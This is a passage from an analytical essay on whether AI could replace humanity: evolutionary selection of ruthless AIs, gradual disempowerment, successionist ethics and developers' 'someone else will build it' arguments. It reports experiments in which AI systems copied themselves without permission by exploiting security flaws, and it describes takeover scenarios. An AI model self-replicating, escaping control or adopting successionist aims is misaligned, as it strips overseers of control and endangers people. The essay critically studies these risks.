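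If developers in the example above find and scrap 10% of the ruthless agents in each generation, a ruthless agent leaves 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, copies for every copy a scrupulous agent leaves, so ruthless agents die out. If developers find only 4%, the figure is 1.008, and ruthless agents still take over, though more slowly. The outcome therefore depends on how well people can detect the traits they don't want, and whether they are willing to give up the profits those traits bring.

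Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could likewise select lethal AIs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", that is, if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, whereas in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises without human direction. Szathmáry warned in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that if we fail to act, we may see a new major transition in evolution, in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". He and his co-authors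 want AI reproduction to stay under complete and centralised human control, nearly the opposite of what Sutton recommends.

Boudry answered that the danger is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge AI systems by their behaviour as the systems become more complex, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission.

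The point about testing is a good one, because it means people may not control selection as well as they think. The experiments are weaker evidence because, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, the copying did not result from evolution. Copies also have to vary in ways that they pass on before selection can change them, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without such variation. Neither side claims that replacement is inevitable. Hendrycks proposes ways to prevent it, including designing AIs' motivations carefully and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

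### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose power even if nobody develops a ruthless AI. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people reasonably well, it says, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't function without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. AI that does people's work more cheaply would remove this dependence on people, which would also weaken people's ability to steer the systems.

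Wages make up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and companies produce for whoever has it. A company that insists on human oversight falls behind its competitors, so even managers who dislike the trend go along with it.

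Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroys its community of believers has usually died out with them. If AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could thrive while harming every human who encounters it.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to today's "rentier states", which rely largely on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can do to its people, but automated security forces might remove that limit.

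Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could meanwhile use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share humans control falls from 100% to 20%. Humans are then twice as rich, but AIs, or the organisations they run, control the other 80%. This is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like prosperity. If AIs' demand then makes land and energy five times as expensive, humans can afford only 40% as much of either as they could at the start. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet their basic needs, and it could end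 in extinction.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight over it, as they have over earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline must continue, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain why each might become ineffective. Opposition is also likely to work better early on, because a strike does not hurt employers once machines have replaced the strikers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects humans to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI, so there may be a period in which people can see the danger and still have leverage.

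A second objection, which *How to Count AIs* emphasises, is that people would keep their votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions because they vote. Norway has earned a lot from oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Both examples suggest institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, and pensioners live in countries that need their children. No state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so history provides no direct test.

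*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. Dependence on AI would permanently disempower humans only if they lost any realistic means of recovering their influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that recovery would be difficult, but these do not show that it would be impossible.

They present their scenario as a substantial risk and warn that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Among other things, they suggest measuring how many decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignored them would gain an advantage. Even the extremely pessimistic estimate they quote from Andrew Critch, an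 AI researcher, falls well short of certainty. He put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result at 50%.

### Extinction, loss of control or merger

"Replacement" covers outcomes that differ enormously for the people involved.

| Scenario | What drives it | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Butler | Dependence on machines | They lose control but survive, like domestic animals. |
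| Moravec | Economic competition | Machines surpass them. Some may merge with machines by transferring their minds. |
| De Garis | War over whether to build godlike machines | Billions die. Extinction is possible if the machines' supporters win. |
| Sutton | The advantage of superior intelligence | They lose power to AI, or some merge with it. He leaves open whether the rest survive. |
| Hendrycks | Selection among competing AIs | They lose control. Extinction is possible. |
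| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | They lose control. Extinction is possible if disempowerment becomes absolute. |

Biologists have also considered how humans and AI could merge. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the two could come to evolve as a unit if children inherited the AI that had helped or hindered their parents. Someone would only need to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares such a union to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells, and calls the idea speculative. Biological reproduction would continue in this kind of merger, so digital life would not replace biological life.

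Sutton includes augmented humans, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but less informative. If a few people used AI implants to become far more intelligent than everyone else and gained power over them, his prediction would have come true even though everyone in charge would still be a biological human.

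## Would the replacement of humans by digital minds be good?

Richard Sutton predicts that AI will succeed humans and also encourages people to welcome it. The second position is separate and needs an ethical argument, which a forecast can't provide. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, describes a group of AI and robotics researchers who predict the end of humanity, and finds it more remarkable that they advocate it.

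Even if the replacement of humans by digital minds were certain and good, that alone would not be a reason to hurry it. A developer who wants to justify speed must also show that replacing humans sooner would be better than doing so later.

How succession would happen also matters. AIs could kill or overpower people, or people could choose, over several generations, to have artificial successors instead of children. Humans and AIs could also live side by side, with neither replacing the other. An argument for one of these outcomes may count against another.

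### Shiller's case for extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should eventually bring about its own extinction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
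3. The land, energy and materials that sustain humans could support much more well-being in artificial creatures.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out at a low cost to the living, by having fewer children in each generation.
6. So once such creatures are possible, humanity should die out and leave its resources to them.

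Shiller's defence of the fourth premise starts from the widely shared judgement that it is wrong to get rich by ruining the climate for later generations. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born into the ruined climate would never have existed under a better policy. If their lives are still worth living, the bad policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the "non-identity problem". Shiller infers that the policy must be wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, he thinks, we have just as much reason to choose a future with artificial successors, because it would contain more well-being.

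One can accept the judgement about climate without going this far. A duty to leave good conditions for whoever comes next is different from a duty to ensure that the happiest possible beings come next. Shiller thinks sceptics could deny that we owe much to future generations, but that few people hold such an extreme view. Accepting only the first duty is less extreme, and it doesn't require anyone to replace humanity.

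Shiller also answers three other objections. To the objection that struggle makes life meaningful, he replies that designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it. To the objection that medicine could perfect humans, he replies that starting afresh would probably still be easier, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he replies that artificial creatures could be more diverse still, and that a token number of humans could remain in small communities. His argument therefore doesn't strictly require extinction.

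The first two premises are the most doubtful. Shiller assumes that designers could choose their creations' character. Today's developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data and then test them to find out how they behave, which gives them much less control. He accepts that people who find his conclusion unacceptable may have reason to reject one of the premises instead. He also considers it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created an artificial mind.

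### What if the successors feel nothing?

An AI could outperform people at everything and still have no experiences. If such AIs replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy what they achieved.

Shiller replies that if artificial neurons do the same job as natural ones, and the resulting creature behaves as we do, we will be under considerable pressure to think it also feels as we do. This is plausible for a close copy of a human brain, but less so for a language model, which has learned from human writing and so can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

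A supporter of replacement could also argue that it is worth the risk that the artificial creatures are not conscious. Suppose the resources that support one human life, worth 10 units of well-being, could instead support artificial lives worth 100 if they are conscious, and the chance that they are is only 50%. Replacing the human then has an expected value of 50, five times the value of keeping the human. Doubt about consciousness would defeat the argument only if the chance fell below 10%.

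But keeping humans until we know whether the creatures are conscious is better than replacing them now. If the creatures are conscious, we can switch, and if not, we still have the human lives. The expected value is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10, or 55, minus whatever people lose by waiting. Replacement can't be undone, so the chance to learn more first is valuable even to someone who accepts every other step of Shiller's argument.

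Conscious successors could also live in misery, or care about things that no human would recognise as worthwhile. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be good, then shift to claiming that the succession we will get by default would be good. This objection is fair, because Shiller imagines designers choosing the happiest possible creatures, whereas companies in a race choose systems that are useful and cheap. Larry Page reportedly believes that freeing digital minds is almost certain to end well, but to justify this he would need some reason to expect competition to produce good lives.

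### Stages of the universe and offspring

Sutton's case is less formal. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so creating intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also counted it among four great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He suggested we could think of AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. He is also open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad".

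A transition can be momentous without being good. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs began a new stage of life on Earth, but it was not good for them. Being open to change is also different from supporting a particular change. Patel gave the example of a Russian in the early 1900s who wanted to be rid of the tsar but should still have asked what would come next before supporting a revolution.

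Patel also questioned how much kinship matters. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, but we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Calling AIs our children doesn't make it safe to hand them power. Sutton himself said it feels like a choice whether to see AIs as offspring or as something alien, and how we choose to see them doesn't determine how they will treat us.

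The comparison with children is also weak. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to kill them. If AIs took over by force, anyone who saw them as humanity's children would have more reason to be appalled. Sutton, quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, answers that we guide and teach children instead of controlling them like machines, and that we should treat AI the same way. But parents do control small children, and a human child is born with a capacity for affection that developers don't know how to guarantee in an AI. Since AIs are designed, as Sutton himself says, their makers are more responsible for how they turn out than parents, who don't design their children's minds.

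Patel proposed giving AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to help with harmful requests, without trying to plan everything they will do. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone agrees on. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children to be honest.

### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium on the subject, thinks the moral aim of AGI should be to create a "worthy successor", to which people would gladly hand over the future. His two criteria for worthiness are consciousness and the growth of what he calls "potentia", roughly the full range of powers living things have for surviving and acting. According to Vox, he told the symposium that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience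 kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it.

These criteria give Faggella a reason to oppose careless development, because an AI that felt nothing would not be worthy. But they don't show that humans must disappear, since consciousness could spread to machines while humans remain. To reach that conclusion, Faggella needs something like Shiller's premise that humans and AIs compete for resources.

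Vox's reporter replied that value is always value *to someone*, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to judge from the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't have one. But a conscious AI would be someone too, and its happiness would matter to it. So the reply shows that human lives don't become worthless when something more impressive comes along, but it doesn't show that the lives of AIs would have no value.

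*Alignment and succession: The ideology of successionism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, criticises attempts to reduce everything valuable to one quantity. For example, some technologists say that complexity is what matters. But on one standard measure, the length of the shortest program that could produce something, random noise is the most complex thing. The essay suggests that "potentia" may seem to avoid such absurd results only because Faggella invented this use of the word. A commenter replied that it means open-ended growth of life that respects individuals. This ideal is more attractive but too vague to tell us when an AI has become worthy.

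The essay also gives the example of someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and "plantier" than real ones. Another commenter objected that a better forest would obviously not be plastic, but might have taller trees, more animals and no mosquitoes, and that many people would be glad to have it. The commenter is right that a successor could be a real improvement. But people can visit a forest and say whether they like it, and no humans would be left to say whether replacing humanity had been a mistake.

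### The argument from thermodynamics

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, looks to physics for guidance. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes his notes on the movement's principles, which argue roughly as follows:

1. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
2. Life arose through this process, and intelligence extends it.
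3. We should therefore help the process to speed up.

Verdon cites the Jarzynski–Crooks theorem in support of the first premise. In a simple form, the theorem implies that a process that raises total entropy by ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is a physical constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why eggs break but don't reassemble themselves. But the theorem only compares a process with its reverse. It doesn't rank all possible futures, so it can't show that the most likely future is the one with the most intelligence or entropy.

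Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow, because a fact about what tends to happen doesn't establish what ought to happen. A forest fire dissipates free energy much faster than the trees did, but that is no reason to start one. And if the laws of physics favoured advanced AI as strongly as Verdon suggests, there would be little need for people to promote it.

### Speciesism and partiality

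Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a term philosophers use for prejudice against animals. The argument behind the term is that a being's species, or the material it is made of, matters no more morally than its race, so if an AI can suffer, its suffering should count as much as a human's.

This is a strong argument for treating conscious AIs well, but it doesn't favour replacing humans with them. If everyone's interests count equally, human interests count as much as those of AIs. Similarly, people who object to speciesism towards pigs don't usually conclude that pigs should replace humans.

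The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and denied that a preference for humans is a prejudice like racism. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death, he observed that racists usually feel obliged to offer a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas "he's a human being" seems to be reason enough to help someone. Williams did not think this preference needed a justification from outside the human point of view, since our values are human values wherever we apply them. He then imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human accepted their argument and agreed to help, Williams thought it would be fair to ask which side that person was on.

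Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, replied that people also ask this question in ethnic conflicts, to silence anyone with doubts. He had a point, because people can use loyalty to a group to excuse terrible treatment of outsiders. But partiality comes in degrees. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's child, but they may not steal medicine from the stranger's child. Similar partiality toward humanity would allow us to refuse to die out for the sake of happier beings, but it would not allow us to torture them.

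*Alignment and succession* defends a similar "territoriality", the view that people may protect their place in the universe without proving that they deserve it. A commenter asked why AIs should not then claim the whole universe for themselves. Perhaps they could, if everyone may favor their own. The view would then offer no protection against a powerful AI, which is a reason to be careful about creating one but doesn't oblige humans to give way.

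People can be partial to humanity without being attached to human DNA. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish" and expects that reaching our potential would probably transform us into something beyond today's humanity. Someone could share that hope and still want continuity. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test", which asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate the plays. If families, lovers and enemies had changed so much that Shakespeare had nothing to offer them, the blog considers that a horror. The test measures how similar our successors would be to us, not how good their lives would be, so it will appeal more to people who agree with Williams than to people who agree with Shiller.

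### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it comforts people who are uneasy about building something dangerous. It may also ease their sadness about becoming obsolete and satisfy a wish to be on the winning side. It draws on respected ideas, such as extending moral concern to women, other races and animals. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may also spread it by winning people's sympathy.

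This does not show that successionism is false. A woman who has to cross a bridge every day may believe it is safe because the alternative is frightening, but the bridge may still be safe. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he set that question aside for most of the essay.

One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* pointed out that the same kind of explanation could apply to people's fear of AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of the appeal of such fear is the feeling of possessing a secret insight with high stakes. Kulveit replied that ethics is so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything they already want to believe, and that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he described. Shiller, who published his argument in *Bioethics* years before the current AI boom, is at least a partial exception.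 His argument needs an answer regardless of what has led other people to similar views.

But Kulveit's explanation does affect how much weight to give developers' opinions. If many of them would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, the fact that some believe it is very little evidence for it.

### Force, choice and coexistence

The arguments apply very differently to the three ways in which succession could happen.

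| Argument | Replacement by force | Voluntary, gradual replacement | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial lives would be better (Shiller) | He rules out force. | Supports it if his assumptions hold. | Supports creating AIs, but would give them most of the resources. |
| AIs are our offspring (Sutton) | Counts against it. | Some support. | Strong support. |
| Favouring humans is speciesist (Page) | Counts against it, since human interests matter equally. | No support by itself. | Supports fair treatment of conscious AIs. |
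| AIs may feel nothing | Strong objection. | Strong objection. | Weaker objection, because humans remain. |
| The living have not consented | Decisive objection. | Weak objection if people choose freely. | Applies if AIs gain power without public agreement. |
| Partiality to humans is legitimate (Williams) | Strong objection. | Lets people refuse. | Lets people limit AIs' share of power. |

The most important issue for developers today is consent. Shiller says that his proposal does not justify imposing extinction on people who don't want it, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. A company that builds a superintelligence it can't control gives the rest of the world no choice. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice successionists would need to use force or trickery.

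Sutton also said that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way you want, because other people will want something different. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to settle the future permanently, but it applies equally to people who would build humanity's successors. One biologist at the New York symposium wanted AI to direct its own evolution and merge with humans, and expected only a select group of people to make it through.

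Voluntary extinction would be very hard to achieve. Suppose 99% of people chose artificial successors, and the other 1% (about 80 million people) kept having three children per couple. Their numbers would grow by half each generation and reach today's population after about 11 generations, or a little over three centuries. Extinction would therefore require nearly everyone to agree for generation after generation, or someone to pressure those who refused. A fall in births would not be voluntary either if AI had made people too poor to raise children. If everyone remained free to choose, Shiller's proposal would probably lead to a world with both humans and AIs.

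Sutton defended coexistence at a conference in 2023. Rifat writes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued we should treat some advanced AIs as citizens, that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical, and that humans already live together peacefully despite having different goals. Sutton made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that there are almost no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to accept, because humans have hunted several species to extinction, including Steller's sea cow, which disappeared within about 30 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741.

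Other benefits of artificial minds also don't depend on replacing anyone. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours had ended. These beings could live alongside human descendants.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Sam Altman's statement in May that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Altman may have been thinking mainly of jobs, since Torres links the statement to anxiety about layoffs. But if advanced AIs turned out to be conscious, using them purely as tools might wrong them, as Sutton warns. A company that doubts it could treat conscious AIs fairly can avoid this problem by not trying to create them.

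## If one developer stopped, would another build it anyway?

A company that decides not to build conscious AI, or advanced AI of any kind, can expect to hear that someone else will build it instead. This is the replaceability argument, which holds that abstaining is pointless because another person or company would do the same thing. AI developers tend to use a more ambitious version:

1. If we don't build advanced AI, someone else will build it about as soon.
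2. They will be less careful than we would be.
3. So the world will be better off if we build it.

The first step alone gives a developer an excuse to build AI, and adding the second makes building it close to a duty. A company could accept both steps and still think that all developers together could stop.

### Why the founders started their companies

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became evidence in a lawsuit between them. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit about 50 of the best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology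 for the world. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

Google had bought DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, the year before. In his email, Altman gave no reason to think Google would be careless and no estimate of how soon it would succeed. He did propose, in an email that OpenAI has published, bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* records that Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped they would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But Altman also suggested delaying a letter supporting regulation until the new lab was under way, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

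The founders soon distrusted one another as well. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that they shared this fear and therefore thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which he could become a dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board the next year.

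Musk later used the replaceability argument against OpenAI. In 2023 he called for a pause in AI development, then launched his own company, xAI, in July. NBC San Diego quotes him as saying he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Two days later he said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). He still considered the technology dangerous, and put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10% to 20% while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*).

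Anthropic, founded by seven former leaders of OpenAI, said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it might prefer AI to advance over centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for. Its main reason for building leading systems itself was research, since some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. This reason depends on what other developers do, because there would be much less need to study such systems if nobody were going to build them.

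Anthropic states the replaceability argument more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave. It calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It adds that commercial success is central to its mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

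Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the arrival of such chatbots by a few months at most. This supports the claim that rivals will fill a gap. But Anthropic withheld only a product and kept its researchers working on better models, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a leading company stopped developing AI.

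In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the essay doesn't discuss the strong incentives that founders, funders and employees would have to speed up, or how Anthropic's work would affect other labs. According to a commenter's summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another critic claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier forward, and later released models that did. Giving that impression is not the same as making a promise, and people may remember it differently. But the incentives Matuschak describes are real, because a company that relies on commercial success for its influence can't fall far behind.

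Each of these careful entrants became another competitor. OpenAI now competes with Google and with companies founded by its own former leaders. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all preparing to go public, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The replaceability argument gives anyone who distrusts the current leaders a reason to enter, and most people who start an AI company will think they are more trustworthy than their rivals. But counting companies overstates how much each one added, since Anthropic's founders would probably have kept building AI at OpenAI.

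### Does it matter who does it?

If a developer's rivals really would build the same system at the same time, would that make it acceptable for the developer to build it?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl. The bandits then feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover thought it absurd to conclude that the bandits did no harm the second time. He held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total, which is one lunch.

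An engineer who says that one person's work makes no noticeable difference can still be partly responsible for a wrong that many people do together. If 3,000 employees together bring AGI forward by nine months, each employee's share is about two hours. If bringing AGI forward that much would be seriously wrong, each employee has done a three-thousandth of that wrong, even though nobody could detect the two hours.

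The bandit example doesn't fully answer the replaceability argument, because the villagers would lose just as many beans if a spare bandit stood ready to replace anyone who dropped out. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he accepted that "someone else will do it" is sometimes a good argument. But it is also a convenient one, and anyone who uses it needs to check that someone else really would do it and to consider side effects, such as the example they set for others.

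In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and not only for how things turn out once everyone else has acted. He described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. On a simple utilitarian view, George should take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will take longer to develop. Williams didn't think George should have to give up convictions central to his life just because someone else has no scruples.

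George's situation resembles that of a careful AI developer, except that George can slow the research by taking the job and working without much zeal. A company that did the same would lose the customers, staff and influence it entered the field to gain, so it has to work about as fast as its rivals.

Williams also accepted that consequences can decide what someone should do. In another of his examples, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. A developer who believes that humanity's survival is at stake could claim to be in Jim's position. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, because the captain has told him, whereas the developer has to guess what its rivals will do and whether its own system will be safer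 than theirs.

The replaceability argument applies to benefits as well as harms. If rivals would have built the same AI at the same time, they would also have brought the same cures for disease. A company that disowns the harms of its work because someone else would have caused them can't also claim credit for the benefits.

### How much would a withdrawal delay AGI?

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". A simple model shows how soon others might build it.

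Suppose five equal teams are trying to build AGI, and each has the same constant chance of succeeding in any given month, independently of the others. If the expected time until the first success is 3 years, one team alone would take 15 years on average. Four teams would take 15 ÷ 4, or 3.75 years, so losing one team delays AGI by nine months. If the other teams absorb 80% of its effort by hiring its staff and winning over its customers, the equivalent of 4.8 teams remain, and the delay shrinks to about six weeks.

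| Who leaves | Teams' worth of effort remaining | Expected time to AGI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 3 years | None |
| One team, and rivals absorb 80% of its effort | 4.8 | 3.125 years | About 6 weeks |
| One team, with no replacement | 4 | 3.75 years | 9 months |
| Two teams, with no replacement | 3 | 5 years | 2 years |
| A developer with half of all effort, with no replacement | 2.5 | 6 years | 3 years |

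Amodei is right about a typical company if rivals absorb most of the lost effort, but he is wrong about one that is much larger than the others and hard to replace. Each departure also causes a longer delay than the one before. With five equal teams, the first to leave delays AGI by nine months, the second by another 15 months, the third by another two and a half years and the fourth by another seven and a half. A company that could persuade others to follow it would therefore have much more influence than its share of the effort suggests.

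The same model applies to a company that joins the race. If a careful company becomes the fifth team, it has a one-in-five chance of being first, but it also brings AGI's expected arrival forward by nine months. Suppose AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if the careful company builds it and a 20% risk if one of its four rivals does. The company's entry then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%). But if nine more months of safety research would have lowered the rivals' risk by more than two percentage points, its entry makes the world less safe. The company might still do some good by persuading its rivals to adopt better safety practices, which is part of Anthropic's case for commercial success.

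The model omits a good deal, and the omissions don't all point the same way:

- **Shared ideas.** Companies learn from one another's publications and products. If the team that leaves was a source of ideas, its rivals will slow down too, and the delay will be longer.
- **Investors.** They might move their money to the remaining companies. But if a leading developer stopped because it thought AGI was too dangerous, they might also become nervous about the whole industry.
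- **Accumulated progress.** A constant chance of success implies that a team gets no closer after years of work. In reality progress builds up, and several teams may be waiting for the same thing. If AGI requires data centres that all five teams will finish in three years, then four of them could leave without delaying it at all.
- **Governments.** A prominent withdrawal could lead to new regulation, which would slow everyone who remained.

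Nobody has good estimates of these effects. A developer that relies on the replaceability argument should at least be able to say what fraction of its effort it expects rivals to absorb, because changing that assumption alone shortens the delay in the model from nine months to six weeks.

### Would China build it if the United States didn't?

Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, he writes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He sees no way to convince them to stop, because AI has economic and military value and there is no way to enforce an agreement. He concludes that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable".

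But he also describes a way of slowing it. If democracies refused to sell chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, they could hold back those countries' progress for a few years and "spend" that time on building AI more carefully. By his own account, then, how far democracies can slow down depends partly on their own export policy. The serious political obstacle he describes is in the United States rather than China. He says American policymakers have largely rejected even such modest measures because there is so much money to be made.

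Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, replied in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was in effect affirming his commitment to racing. He also complained that Amodei said nothing about building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Amodei has since moved somewhat in that direction. In June 2026 he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government be able to block the release of models that fail independent safety tests, and in September he wrote that developers should slow down within the limits of the American lead.

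In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2025 plan focused on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Neither plan makes superintelligence the target, though some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build AGI. Public plans are imperfect evidence, because a government could pursue superintelligence in secret. But the United States has misjudged a rival's intentions before, as it did with Germany and the atomic bomb.

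The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in infrastructure looks larger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although definitions of a data centre vary and counting them does not measure computing power.

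If all American companies stopped developing AGI, the delay could be much longer than China's seven-month lag, because Chinese companies learn from American research and products. Suppose American companies are three years from AGI and Chinese companies are seven months behind them. If the Chinese companies kept up their pace after the American ones stopped, AGI would arrive seven months late. If they advanced only half as fast, their remaining 43 months of work would take 86 months, and AGI would arrive more than four years late. The half-speed figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would advance without American ones to follow.

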